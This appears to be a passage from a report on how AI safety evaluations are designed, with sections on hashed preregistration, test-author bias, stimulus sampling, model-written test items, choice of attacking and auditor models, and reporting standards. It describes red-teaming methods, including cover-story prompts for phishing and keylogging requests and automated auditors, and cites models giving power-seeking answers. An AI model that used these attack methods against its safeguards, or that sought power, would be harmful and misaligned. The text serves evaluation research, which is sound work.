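A public registration would normally include the items, but evaluators often have to keep them secret. They can publish a cryptographic hash of the item file instead. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to reconstruct the file from the string or to make a second file that produces the same string.

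An evaluator would put the items, rubric and decision rule in one file, add a long random number and compute a hash of the file. The random number would prevent anyone from using the hash to check guesses about the contents. The evaluator would then publish the hash with a timestamp from an independent authority and run the test. Later, an auditor with the right clearance could receive the file, recompute the hash and compare it with the published one. A match would show that the evaluator had not changed the file since the timestamp. The evaluator could also hash each item separately, so that an auditor could check a random sample without receiving the whole set.

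Software for part of this already exists. The tool described on Manifund stores nine facts about an evaluation, including its metric, dataset and pass threshold, then hashes the record and obtains a timestamp. Its developer claims only that it proves someone set the threshold first, not that the result is correct, and says that adoption is close to zero. No one appears to have published a hash of a hazardous item set for a dangerous capability evaluation, so this use remains a proposal.

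A hash has some weaknesses that a readable plan does not. An evaluator could register twenty different item sets and later reveal only the one that gave a convenient score. Some registries look for near-duplicate plans, as Thomas and colleagues point out, but they cannot do this with hashes, because almost identical files have unrelated hashes. A timestamp also does not show that the test took place after registration. The tool's developer describes linking the commitment to the run as the tool's main remaining technical gap. Registering the hash before the evaluator gets access to the model would solve this timing problem without new software, if the model's developer confirms the date of access.

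Depositing the items with a trusted third party would also solve the first problem, because the third party could count the registrations and read them. Carro and colleagues allow for plans that evaluators share only with secure third parties or review boards. A government institute that already handles hazardous material would be a natural choice, but it would have to protect another copy of the items, and companies would have to trust it with them. Evaluators could publish a hash when they deposit the items, so the public would at least know that a commitment existed.

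These measures may be unnecessary where trust already exists. One assurance firm told the tool's developer that the firm's assessment plans fix the criteria before testing. A client who trusts the firm gains little from a cryptographic proof. The public gains more from such a proof when a company tests its own model and a particular result would delay the release.

### Surprising leads and poor items

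The evidence that preregistration improves research comes mostly from psychology. Vaccaro cites several comparisons in which preregistered studies tended to report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. One, by Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, compared the standard psychology literature with Registered Reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the results are known. We would expect this pattern if preregistration prevents false findings, but researchers chose whether to preregister, and those who did may have been more careful anyway or may have tested hypotheses that were less likely to be true. Registered Reports also remove the journal's preference for positive results, so comparing them with the standard literature does not isolate the benefit of having a plan.

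Some testers worry that a fixed plan would stop them from following up on a surprising result. This matters more in safety testing than in psychology, because the testers could miss a danger. A plan that ruled out unscheduled runs would have stopped OpenAI's experts from checking whether Astra's browser attack worked on the public release.

Vaccaro answers that researchers may explore freely if they label the results as exploratory. In a dangerous capability evaluation, the label should limit what evaluators infer from a discovery, not whether they act on it. If an expert finds during the exploratory part that a model can break into a well-defended network, the company should respond immediately, but the evaluator should not add that success to the registered success rate. Evaluators can also plan for surprises. The AI Security Institute starts with quick automated tests and moves to expert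 red-teaming and studies with human participants if the results are concerning. A registration could state which scores would trigger each step.

Preregistration can also commit an evaluator to a bad test. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling*, a blog post about models that make statistical predictions, warns that registration does not guarantee greater construct validity. For example, registering WMDP's biology questions would not have removed the clues in their answer options.

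Hong and colleagues ran into a version of this problem despite careful planning. They chose their sample size on the assumption that 18.8% of people without language models and 40.4% of people with them would complete the core tasks, but only about 6% of participants did. The researchers later calculated that, because the tasks were so hard for novices, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Because the assumptions were registered, readers could see how far off they were, but registration could not make the tasks easier or the sample larger.

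Registration also does not remove differences between authors who each follow their plan. Every team in Landy and colleagues' project could have registered its materials before collecting data, and their results would still have conflicted.

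## Spreading the writing across authors, sampling rules and models

A registered plan commits authors to a procedure, but they still decide what to write. Evaluators can limit any one author's influence by recruiting people with different interests, using a sampling rule to make some of the choices, or having language models write some of the items. These methods shift choices to whoever picks the authors, designs the rule or instructs the model.

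### Authors with different interests

Adding authors does not remove a bias that they share, so their interests matter as well as their number. A developer that tests its own model usually benefits from a low score, which lets it release the model sooner and with fewer restrictions. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar danger in tests of whether AI systems treat groups of people unfairly. In discrimination hacking ("d-hacking"), a developer settles, possibly without intending to cheat, on a test that its system passes even though the system discriminates in practice.

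Outside evaluators have interests too. A contractor may want the developer to hire it again, and a government institute may depend on the developer for early access. A firm that sells red-teaming gains more from an alarming result. Payment can also affect which items people write. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) point out in *STAR* that red-teamers who explore freely tend to drift towards familiar or easily exploited weaknesses, and that rewarding easily recognised harms can make this worse. This produces many similar attacks and leaves other weaknesses untested.

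In *When No Benchmark Exists*, Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that a test used to choose between models is more credible if none of those models' developers controls it. A sceptic can then rerun the test with a stronger attacker and publish the result.

Most qualified authors have a stake in the outcome, so it may be more practical to recruit people whose interests conflict. A developer could nominate five authors and its critics another five, all working from the same brief. If each wrote 20 items, the difference between the two groups' average scores would have a margin of error of about 21 points under the earlier assumptions. Only a large gap would therefore be clear evidence of bias, but publishing both averages would let readers see whether the conclusion depended on one side's items.

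When authors work independently, the overlap between their lists can also be used to estimate how many cases they all missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in a second. Suppose one author lists 40 ways in which a model might help with fraud, another lists 30, and 20 appear on both lists. The first author found two-thirds of the second's ideas, so the first list probably contains about two-thirds of all the ways, which implies a total of 60. Together the authors found 50, so they missed about ten. Authors tend to think of the same obvious cases first, so the true number missing is probably higher.

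### What authors may know

Students in Strickland and Suben's experiment slanted their sentences towards the hypothesis they were given, so test authors should know as little as possible about what result anyone expects. They need to know the threat model, the tools the tested model will have and what counts as success, but not the model's name, its earlier scores, the threshold or what the other authors have written.

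A biologist who receives an urgent request for test questions can guess that a release is near. An evaluator can avoid this by commissioning a large bank of questions well in advance and drawing from it at random when a model arrives. The authors then cannot tailor their questions to a particular model, though they may still have views about AI in general.

Authors who never see how models perform may write items that are far too easy or too hard. To give them some idea of the right difficulty, a coordinator could try a few practice items on an older model, send every author the same advice (for example, that tasks should need more steps), and exclude the practice items from the test. Authors would still be unable to select items based on how the model under test performs.

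Attack prompts are harder to write without seeing the model's answers, because real attackers adapt to those answers. Evaluators could ask independent authors to write the harmful goals without access to the model, then give separate attackers a fixed budget for pursuing them. The attackers would still influence the success rate, but they could not replace a difficult goal with an easier one.

### Keeping the items from the developer

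Independent authorship helps little if the developer can train on the items before the test. A custodian therefore keeps the held-out items until the final run. The developer can be its own custodian, as OpenAI was for its private version of ExploitBench, but outsiders must then trust that the people training the model never used the items.

The AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), which NIST (2026) launched in July, gives these roles to different organisations. Data providers submit an original dataset that others cannot access, along with a task to perform on it. Model providers submit models. NIST, as a neutral third party, runs the models on the same data with the same metrics and publishes the scores with measures of uncertainty. According to NIST's *FAQs*, it treats both data and models as controlled unclassified information, a US government category for material that is sensitive but not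 secret.

NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* does not yet test dangerous capabilities. It started with three tests and results from a single model, and its first tasks are image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. NIST hopes to run hundreds of tests eventually, but even then some attack scenarios may be too hazardous for a system designed for unclassified material.

The programme's held-out sets prevent a developer from training on the answers, but if one provider supplies the dataset for a task, that provider's choices still affect every score. NIST warns in its FAQs that performance on AITE's tasks should not be expected to carry over to new data and tasks, though some generalisation might become possible with many datasets, by the same reasoning as in the formula for several authors. NIST also plans to choose early data providers partly by how easily their tests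 fit into the system, so the first datasets will not be a random sample.

Developers can learn from scores even if the test items stay secret. Suppose a developer submits ten equally capable versions of a model, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points. The highest-scoring version will score about 5 points above its true level on average, and the developer can release that version and cite its score. A custodian can prevent this by limiting submissions or by reporting every score a developer has received.

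Sending items to a model on the developer's own servers also gives the developer a copy of them. The alternative is for the developer to hand over the model, which is among its most valuable assets. In March 2026, CAISI agreed to work on this problem with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for computing on data that stays private. According to NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026), they will research ways to run evaluations when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. This is a research agreement, so evaluators cannot yet rely on a finished service.

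Secrecy also makes faults harder to find. O'Brien and colleagues could find the clues in WMDP's answer options because anyone can download the questions. A custodian should therefore let a few independent reviewers check the items before the run, and publish any harmless items when it retires them.

### Sampling by rule

Even authors with no stake in the result tend to write the examples that come to mind first. Simonsohn, Montealegre and Evangelidis (2025) argue in *Stimulus Sampling Reimagined* that psychologists usually choose their materials without a system or a record that would let anyone repeat the choice. They propose Mix-and-Match instead, a type of stratified sampling, in which a researcher divides the possible materials into groups and draws from each one so that none is left out by accident. They also propose a disclosure form on which researchers report how they designed their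 study.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a chatbot refuses to help with petty deception. An author working from memory might write ten requests for fake restaurant reviews. An evaluator could instead apply the idea of stratified sampling like this:

1. Write down the claim, which is that the model refuses because the request would deceive someone.
2. List other features that might affect the answer, such as who would be deceived and whether the user wants a new text or help with a draft.
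3. Combine these features into a grid, and decide how many requests to put in each cell.
4. Let a rule choose the details. For example, a random number could pick the type of business from a public directory.
5. Pair each request with a harmless twin that is as similar as possible but deceives nobody.
6. Record the grid, the lists and the random numbers, so that someone else could repeat the selection.

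With three kinds of victim and two kinds of help, the grid has six cells.

| Who is deceived | Write a new text | Improve the user's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Reviews of a restaurant by invented diners | Make a set of invented reviews sound less alike |
| A teacher | An essay for a student to submit as their own | Reword a copied essay to hide its source |
| An employer | A reference from a manager who does not exist | Make an invented reference sound more official |

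The twin of the first request could ask for restaurant reviews, clearly labelled as samples, to test a website's layout. If the model refuses both requests, it may be reacting to the subject of reviews rather than to the deception. If it writes the labelled samples but not the fake reviews, the evaluator has better evidence that deception caused the refusal.

The rule stops the author from filling the test with one kind of request, but the author still chooses the features and much of the wording. Another evaluator might have included conversation length, which can matter. In one experiment by Zollo and colleagues, the larger of two Gemma models seemed less discriminatory when asked single questions but behaved worse than the smaller one in the middle of a conversation. A grid of only single questions would have ranked the two models wrongly for a product that holds conversations.

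### Ten items or several hundred

Mix-and-Match is part of a wider dispute about how many stimuli an experiment needs. Simonsohn (2025), in *Stimulus Plots*, says that five to ten can be more than enough in many situations, but cites Judd and colleagues as an example of earlier work that calls for dozens or even hundreds. *Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* refers to simulations suggesting that researchers may need more than 100 to detect smaller effects. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* adds that replications should use new but comparable stimuli, and often more of them.

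In the older view, the goal is external validity, so the chosen stimuli should show what would happen with others the researcher might have chosen. Simonsohn and his co-authors aim for internal validity. They want to be sure that the chosen stimuli produce an effect for the reason the researcher gives, which depends more on how researchers choose stimuli than on how many they use. Wells and Windschitl had moved partly in this direction in 1999, when they warned that failing to sample stimuli also threatens construct validity.

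WMDP's biology questions illustrate Simonsohn's point, because the correct option is the longest in many of them. Adding a thousand questions by authors with the same habit would not have removed that clue. Ten questions with options of equal length would have better tested whether a model was using length as a clue.

Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate usefully, though. If a model complies with 30% of requests, eight independently chosen requests give a margin of error of about 32 points, and a hundred give about 9 points. Neither figure includes differences between authors. An evaluator who reports a compliance rate or compares it with a threshold therefore needs the larger samples of the older approach, as well as several authors.

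A rate also depends on the mix of items. Suppose the model complies with 20% of requests to write a deceptive text and 60% of requests to improve one. A grid with equal numbers of each gives an average of 40%, but if nine out of ten real requests were to improve a text, the rate in practice would be 56%. Simonsohn notes an older proposal by the psychologist Egon Brunswik to choose stimuli in proportion to how often they occur in everyday experience. An evaluator who wants a rate for ordinary use should choose items this way, or weight the cells by frequency, as Yu and colleagues suggest.

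An evaluator could use the two approaches in sequence, first running a small grid of matched pairs to find out whether the model responds to the danger or to something else, then writing a few hundred items to estimate the rate. Most of the effort in the second stage goes into writing the items. The article on planned missingness is partly about how to keep human participants from tiring when there are many stimuli to judge, a problem that evaluators of language models do not have.

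### Instructions assembled from parts

A rule can also determine what human red-teamers attack while leaving the wording to them. Google DeepMind's STAR (2024) assembled each person's instructions from up to five parameters: the safety rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic, and sometimes a demographic group to target. The program filled in values at random, except that red-teamers chose their own topic. The 225 participants produced 8,360 conversations averaging about 16 turns.

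Weidinger and colleagues compared a sample of these conversations with two earlier red-teaming collections, one from Anthropic and one from the hacker conference DEF CON. They plotted all the conversations on a map that placed similar meanings close together, and judged by eye that STAR's covered the map well, with little clustering. But when they counted conversations by topic, the three largest of 20 topic groups contained 56% of STAR's, compared with 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's.

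STAR's largest groups were about gender bias, medicine and racism, which reflected its instructions. The researchers also mapped real conversations that users had flagged because a model behaved badly. The three largest groups of flagged conversations were about advice, software and images, and refusals. They made up 55% of the flagged conversations but only 2% of STAR's. The two collections did not need to match, because STAR tested a particular safety policy and users flag many things unrelated to safety. But the comparison shows that parameters can spread attacks evenly only over the area their designer chose. That choice can have a large effect, since Feffer and colleagues found that the domain of risk named in the instructions mattered nearly as much as the model under test.

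Weidinger and colleagues say that parameterised instructions gave more detailed information about failures at no extra cost. The number of parameters is limited because each one gives the red-teamer more to keep in mind during the conversation.

STAR also varied the authors on purpose. Members of the targeted demographic group wrote half of the attacks on it, and outsiders wrote the other half. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities could assign authors in the same way, for example by giving each part of a grid to both biologists and security specialists. They could then measure how much the author's background matters.

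### Faults in model-written items

Language models can fill a grid much faster than people. In 2022, Anthropic published about 24,500 multiple-choice questions about what a model would do, for example when offered a chance to gain power. People wrote about a third of the questions and language models wrote the rest, with both covering the same 16 categories. The set therefore allows a rare comparison between human and model authors, although it tests stated inclinations rather than dangerous capabilities.

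Researchers who later audited the set found that the share of answers showing the tested inclination differed between human-written and model-written questions by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Claude 3 Haiku. In the most extreme case, Haiku gave the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. The differences were statistically significant in 14 categories, but this calculation used repeated runs on the same questions. It therefore shows that the gaps were not random variation between runs, but doesn't show how large they would be with new questions.

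Both parts of the set had faults, including incorrect answer keys, missing answer options and hints about the expected answer. A language model from a different company gave the model-written questions an average quality rating of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2. Language models may share preferences about style, so these ratings are weak evidence that the model-written questions were better. They do suggest that evaluators should check human-written questions before using them as the standard.

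When the auditors had a newer model write replacement questions, the gap between human and model authors fell to 2 or 3 points, though only after they told the model which topics the humans had covered. Better models had probably fixed many of the crude errors, but some of the agreement came from copying the humans' topics.

The auditors also used a simple test to find bad questions. They asked a model for the best possible answer to each question, then for the worst. If the answer did not change, the question was often confusing, mislabelled or so offensive that the model refused to answer it.

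Models can also write many items that hardly differ. Simonsohn (2025), in *LinkedOut*, discusses an experiment on racial discrimination in which economists used AI to make 197 pairs of profile photographs, each showing a Black and a White version of a young man. They sent more than 30,000 connection requests from the fictitious profiles, and people accepted those with a White photograph about 3 percentage points more often. The effect varied between pairs no more than chance alone would produce. This surprised Simonsohn until he looked at the photographs with the most extreme results and could not be confident that they showed more than one White man and one Black man. The economists replied that uniform photographs had some benefits for their study.

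A thousand attack prompts from one model with one set of instructions may all share the same weakness. In the formula for several authors, an evaluator should count them as one author unless there is evidence that they vary more than one author's prompts would.

### Which model writes the attacks

Zollo and colleagues measured how much the choice of attacking model can affect test results. They had seven language models each write 1,000 question templates meant to provoke offensive remarks about a group of people. They inserted "women" into the templates, put the questions to four chatbots and measured how often the answers were toxic. The seven models all followed the same general method, so this was similar to giving seven authors the same brief.

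The combined results suggested that Llama3-8B had the weakest protection against offensive speech about women. But it looked like the fairest of the four on questions written by Mistral-7B, which a tester could reasonably have chosen as the attacker. A developer using only that attacker could have released the worst chatbot believing it was the best. The experiment used small models that are now old, and its main comparison covered one group of people, but it still shows that one attacker can reverse a ranking. Zollo and colleagues recommend using a panel of different attacking methods.

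In newer tests, the attacking model often holds a conversation with the model under test. Gautam and colleagues studied this with SimpleAudit, a tool they built for organisations that need to compare models in languages or fields with no established safety test. A person writes a short scenario, an "auditor" model plays the user, and a scorer grades the conversation. They tried many combinations of tested model, auditor and scorer on eight Norwegian scenarios. The tested models included ordinary versions and versions altered to stop refusing requests.

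For each choice, they calculated partial η², the share of the variation in scores that the choice explains after setting aside what the other two explain. The shares therefore need not add up to 1.

| Auditors and scorers included | Tested model | Auditor | Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that run on local computers | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| The same models and GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.18 |

With only local models, the auditor and the scorer mattered about equally. Gautam and colleagues argue that the auditor matters more when the aim is to compare models. A strict scorer tends to lower every model's score, so much of its effect cancels out in the difference between two models. Changing the auditor changes the questions, which can change the difference itself. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they did not measure how much of the scorer's effect cancels out.

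This does not contradict Khan and Hadfield-Menell, who found that the scorer affected unsafe rates more than the prompts did. Their prompts were fixed, while an auditor can adapt its prompts to the tested model's replies. They also measured absolute unsafe rates, which a strict scorer affects directly.

With GPT-5 as the auditor, even the ordinary models scored so badly that the differences between them almost disappeared. A weak auditor, however, may never push hard enough to reveal a flaw. Evaluators should use the strongest auditor available when looking for the worst a model will do, but when comparing two models they need one that sometimes fails.

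Gautam and colleagues then tested Petri, Anthropic's open-source auditing tool, which scores conversations on 38 scales. On the "concerning" scale, Petri separated ordinary from altered models almost perfectly, and neither the auditor nor the scorer had much influence on the scores. This is encouraging, but removing a model's refusals is such a drastic change that almost any competent auditor should detect it. The main protocol also used the same model as auditor and scorer, which makes it hard to tell which of the two matters more.

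Conversations of this kind take a lot of computing. In SimpleAudit, the tested model accounted for about 48% of the text processed, the auditor for 34% and the scorer for 18%. Petri used about 1.7 times as much text overall. Gautam and colleagues used only one set of scenarios because testing many would have exceeded their budget. Their figures therefore do not show how much the results depend on who wrote the scenarios. They also warn that a set that is too narrow will produce precise evidence about only part of what the test is meant to measure.

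### Searching among ordinary requests

A model can be more useful when it looks for situations that nobody thought to put in the instructions. In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) searched for categories of ordinary request that lead a model to break its developer's principles. Each category covers requests that many real users might make, such as requests in Chinese about family roles, rather than one strange prompt.

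One model proposes categories, and another writes varied requests in each. The researchers trained both on public collections of real users' requests so that the generated requests would resemble ordinary ones. The model under test answers them, and a scorer estimates how badly each answer breaks a given principle. A filter marks down requests that openly ask for bad behaviour, because the aim is to find unexpected violations. The search then concentrates on the categories with the worst scores.

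Rahn and colleagues tested seven models against 12 principles, such as not being sexist and not encouraging illegal behaviour. Their two search methods consistently found worse categories than random sampling did with the same number of requests. One model was far more likely to predict that AI would rule humanity when a question about future technology was in Chinese and asked for an ordered list. A human author would be unlikely to try that combination.

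The search deliberately selects the worst categories, so its results don't measure how often the model breaks a principle in ordinary use. An evaluator could estimate that rate for a category by checking how common the category is. If a category made up one in 10,000 requests and the model broke a principle in 30% of them, the category would account for about 30 violations per million requests.

The method also depends on people's choices. Researchers supplied the 12 principles, and the search can find only violations that the scorer recognises. The search will seldom propose serious attempts to make a weapon, because they are rare in ordinary traffic.

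### When a model adds something new

A model that writes tests widens coverage when the variety in them comes from a source other than its instructor's imagination. Rahn and colleagues drew that variety from real users' requests, and an auditor gets some of it from the tested model's replies. A sampling grid can also add variety if people with different backgrounds design it.

If a person gives a model the categories, a few examples and the scoring rubric, the model will mostly produce more of what that person already had in mind. Discarding items the person dislikes narrows the set further. Using several models helps only where the models differ, and models trained on similar text may all overlook the same thing.

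Evaluators can check for this by having different people write separate briefs and comparing the resulting items. The method for counting fish is misleading if they use the same brief twice. Suppose a model lists 40 ways to misuse a product, then lists 40 again on a second run, and 38 appear on both lists. The model has probably repeated itself, but the calculation gives a total of about 42, which suggests that it has found nearly everything.

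## Analysing and reporting results item by item

An evaluator who recruits a varied group of authors can still hide the differences between their test items by publishing only an average. A compliance rate of 40% could mean that the model complies with every request two times in five, or that it always complies with 40% of the requests and never with the rest. A company would need to respond differently in each case, and the evaluator usually has the data to tell which one applies.

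### Stimulus plots

Simonsohn and his co-authors recommend that psychologists draw a stimulus plot, which shows the result for each stimulus separately. One panel shows the average response to each stimulus in each condition. The other ranks the differences between conditions by size, next to a line showing how much they would vary if every stimulus had the same true effect. That line slopes because chance alone makes results differ, just as five people who each flip 20 coins are unlikely to all get exactly ten heads.

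A model's success rate will vary between items by chance even when the items are equally hard, so only a spread wider than chance would produce needs an explanation. For example, if a model has a 30% chance of success on each of 20 items and the evaluator runs every item ten times, the model will typically succeed about six times on its best item and once or not at all on its worst.

Simonsohn reanalysed two published psychology studies in this way. In one, researchers asked whether people find it more acceptable to reveal someone's secret misdeed if the misdeed was intentional. They wrote 20 pairs of short stories, or vignettes, each with an intentional and an unintentional version. The average ratings were 3.20 and 2.55, a highly significant difference in the predicted direction. But only 11 of the 20 pairs individually showed a significant effect, and nearly half showed little or none.

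The extreme cases suggested why. The largest effect came from a story about a man who cut himself, either deliberately to cope with emotional pain or by accident while chopping vegetables. People may have wanted to reveal the deliberate injury to get him help rather than to punish a misdeed. The smallest effect came from a story about a woman who hid opera tickets from her husband as a surprise, which is hardly a misdeed. Simonsohn calls these explanations speculation, and the original conclusion may well be right. Researchers can use the plot to decide which stories to examine and what to change in the next study.

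In the other study, on "power posing" (adopting an expansive posture), 105 undergraduates chose partners for a task from photographs. They chose Black partners 23% of the time in one type of pose and 22% in the other, and the researchers concluded that pose did not affect people's willingness to interact with them. But students chose one Black partner 47% of the time when his pose was closed and 13% when it was expansive. About half of the effects for individual partners were significant, some in each direction, and they cancelled out in the average.

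Ignoring direction, the effect averaged 12.7 percentage points for Black partners and 11.0 for White ones. Chance inflates both figures, because random differences cannot cancel out once their signs are removed. If about half the students saw each pose, chance alone would produce an average of 6 or 7 points. The observed averages are well above that, but Simonsohn could not explain the rest because the paper did not include the photographs and its authors did not share them when he asked.

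A mixed model would not have revealed either problem, because researchers who fit one usually assume that the stimuli's effects are symmetric around the average and seldom report the estimates for individual stimuli.

Stimulus plots should work even better for AI evaluations than for psychology. An evaluator can run each item as many times as needed to measure a model's performance on it precisely, and can colour the points by author to see whether one person's items produce different results. To compare two models, the evaluator would plot the difference in their scores on each item.

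### Two authors with the same average

An invented example shows how much an average can hide in a misuse evaluation. Two authors each write four prompts to test whether a model will help with online crime. Both authors use the same two requests, writing each one once plainly and once with a cover story. The evaluator runs each prompt 20 times and counts how often the model complies.

| Request | How the user asks | Author A | Author B |
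|---|---|---|---|
| A phishing email | Plainly | 0 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| A phishing email | With a cover story | 18 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| A program that secretly records typing | Plainly | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| A program that secretly records typing | With a cover story | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| All prompts | | 40% | 40% |

A cover story raised compliance from 5% to 75% on A's prompts and lowered it from 75% to 5% on B's. Someone who saw only the bottom row would miss this and think that B had confirmed A's result. An evaluator who estimated the author variance from the two averages would get zero.

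The evaluator would have to read the prompts to find out why. Perhaps in A's plain requests the user admitted wanting to rob people, while in B's the user asked for an email from a bank telling customers to confirm their details and gave no purpose. A's cover story might have been a believable request from a company's security trainer, and B's an elaborate tale of the kind that developers train models to distrust. All eight results would then have the same explanation, which is that the model complies when nothing in the prompt looks suspicious.

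The matching averages are a coincidence, and 40% is not a useful estimate of how often the model helps criminals. If the company saw only A's results and trained the model to distrust cover stories, it would still answer B's plain requests. The evaluator should write new prompts that vary the cover story and the signs of bad intent separately, and have experts check whether B's plain requests were harmful at all. More runs of these eight prompts would not settle either question.

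### Shortening a test with item response theory

Item-level results can also show which items contribute most to a benchmark's ranking of models. One way to find these items is item response theory, the educational-testing method that Stewart and colleagues used on HarmBench. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) applied it to six safety benchmarks, with results from 29 to 82 models on each.

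In their version, each model has a safety ability, θ, and each item has a difficulty, b, and a discrimination, a. The probability that the model responds safely is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty responds safely half the time. Discrimination controls how sharply the item separates safer models from less safe ones. On an item with a difficulty of 1 and a discrimination of 2, models with abilities of 0 and 2 would respond safely 12% and 88% of the time. If the discrimination were 0.5, the figures would be 38% and 62%, so a single response would be much weaker evidence of which model was safer.

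The information an item provides about a particular model is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's probability of answering correctly and a is the item's discrimination, or how sharply that probability rises with ability. If two items are equally difficult and one has four times the discrimination of the other, it provides 16 times as much information about a model whose ability matches that difficulty. An adaptive test starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, chooses the most informative item for that estimate, updates the estimate after the response and repeats.

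Choosing items adaptively can greatly reduce the number needed. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, Spagliardi and colleagues needed only six adaptively chosen items per model to rank ten new models in nearly the same order as the full benchmark. The rankings had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. For WMDP's biology questions, 78 of the 1,273 gave a correlation of 0.90. But random items did equally well on HarmBench, and on a multiple-choice test called SafetyBench, about 556 random items did better than 3,000 chosen ones.

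A short test of this kind reproduces the result of one benchmark, including its faults. If models can score higher on the full set of WMDP questions by picking the longest option, they can probably do the same on a subset chosen to match its ranking. We cannot tell from the subset how the models would rank on another author's items. The correlation of 0.90 measures agreement between rankings, so it does not show that six or 78 items are enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

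Shortening a test is particularly risky in safety work. When Spagliardi and colleagues chose fixed subsets, they discarded items whose results hardly varied between models. With fewer than 100 models, their cutoff removes items on which every model behaved the same way. Removing these items makes sense for ranking those models, but an evaluator would want to know if a new model complied with a request that every earlier model had refused. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that an item's difficulty and discrimination depend on the models tested.

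If a few items largely determine a ranking, whoever wrote them has a large influence on it. Discrimination varied most on WMDP's biology questions, so an evaluator who uses that benchmark should check the most discriminating questions first. These questions might separate models because they test important knowledge, or because only the better models notice a clue. Shorter tests could also reduce author effects if evaluators used the savings to add items from more authors.

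### What companies disclose about their items

Readers can do this analysis only if evaluators publish enough detail. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies before proposing *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities. The standard has 28 criteria, and a report can satisfy each one fully, partly or not at all.

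Several of the criteria concern the items:

- The report gives at least one example item with an answer, redacted if necessary, and explains whether it is typical in difficulty and relevance.
- It gives the number of items, and if the evaluator used only part of a longer test, how they chose that part.
- It describes the qualifications and employers of the people who wrote the answer key or scoring rubric, and the developer's own role if it helped to create the test.
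- It explains how the evaluators checked the answer key or rubric and what they did with ambiguous questions.
- It gives the scores that would count as strong evidence for or against a dangerous capability, and whether the evaluators chose them before the run.

These would help a reader notice many of the problems that authors can introduce. But the checklist does not require evaluators to report how many people wrote the items, or to break down results by author or item. An evaluator could meet every criterion with a test that one person wrote. McCaslin and colleagues stress that they assess the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a bad test can get full marks if it is thoroughly documented.

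In October 2025, Reed and colleagues used STREAM to compare company reports from the previous spring on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose these reports because they were among the most detailed available. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by one or more reports, but no report met the other seven. None gave an example question from its chemical or biological benchmarks, fully explained how the testers got the best performance from the model, or stated which concrete results would have changed the company's conclusion.

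The reports omitted a lot of information about even the best-documented tests. OpenAI's report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for its best-documented test, which covered laboratory protocols. The best results for Anthropic and Google DeepMind were 11 of 23 and 5 of 19. Two analysts independently assessed most of the tests, and the companies had a chance to object, but Reed and colleagues accept that reasonable people could grade some criteria differently. The reports are also more than a year old, and OpenAI's later account of TroubleshootingBench describes the scientists who wrote the questions and gives the number of protocols.

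One test in the Claude Opus 4 report shows why an example question matters. It had 33 private questions about biological weapons, including "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". Reed and colleagues point out that readers could not tell whether the questions required recall or planning, whether they were precise or open-ended, or whether a general summary was enough to earn credit.

Those details could change what a score means. A model that could not plan at all could still have scored 76% if 25 of the 33 questions had asked for facts and eight had asked for plans, but no more than 24% if the proportions had been reversed. The reader could not tell which kind of test had produced the score. Even if the test were perfectly described, a score near 50% on 33 questions would have a margin of error of about 17 percentage points, before allowing for differences between authors.

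### Evaluation Cards and official guidance

Evaluation Cards, the database described earlier that has no preregistration entries, is more permissive. Reuel and colleagues developed its reporting framework from a review of 52 papers and interviews with evaluators and policy staff. The framework covers a test's design, including how its authors developed the items, as well as its publication and maintenance. The database turns part of the framework into 28 fields, fills them automatically from public sources where it can and shows readers which are empty. It doesn't require anyone to complete every field, and it gives no grades.

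The median benchmark had information in only three of the 28 fields (10.7%). This probably makes documentation look worse than it is. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record from the tool that extracts descriptions from papers and data repositories, so some of the missing details may exist elsewhere. The lack of independent checks is more worrying. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one organisation had reported a result. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the database's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases.

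These comparisons still do not show who wrote each test item. Evaluation Cards traces each score to a benchmark subcategory and a scoring rule, but not to an individual item or its author.

In January 2026, the US government's CAISI released a draft of NIST AI 800-2, a set of voluntary practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the draft covers choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. The comment period closed on 31 March, but NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early December.

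*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that, under NIST's draft, evaluators should document what they want to measure and whether each benchmark measures it directly or only by proxy. They should also report confidence intervals or standard errors and limit their claims to what the benchmark covers. An evaluator who followed this advice would at least have to justify basing a claim about biological risk on one author's questions. But the draft concerns automated benchmarks, so it does not settle how to report a red-team exercise with human attackers.

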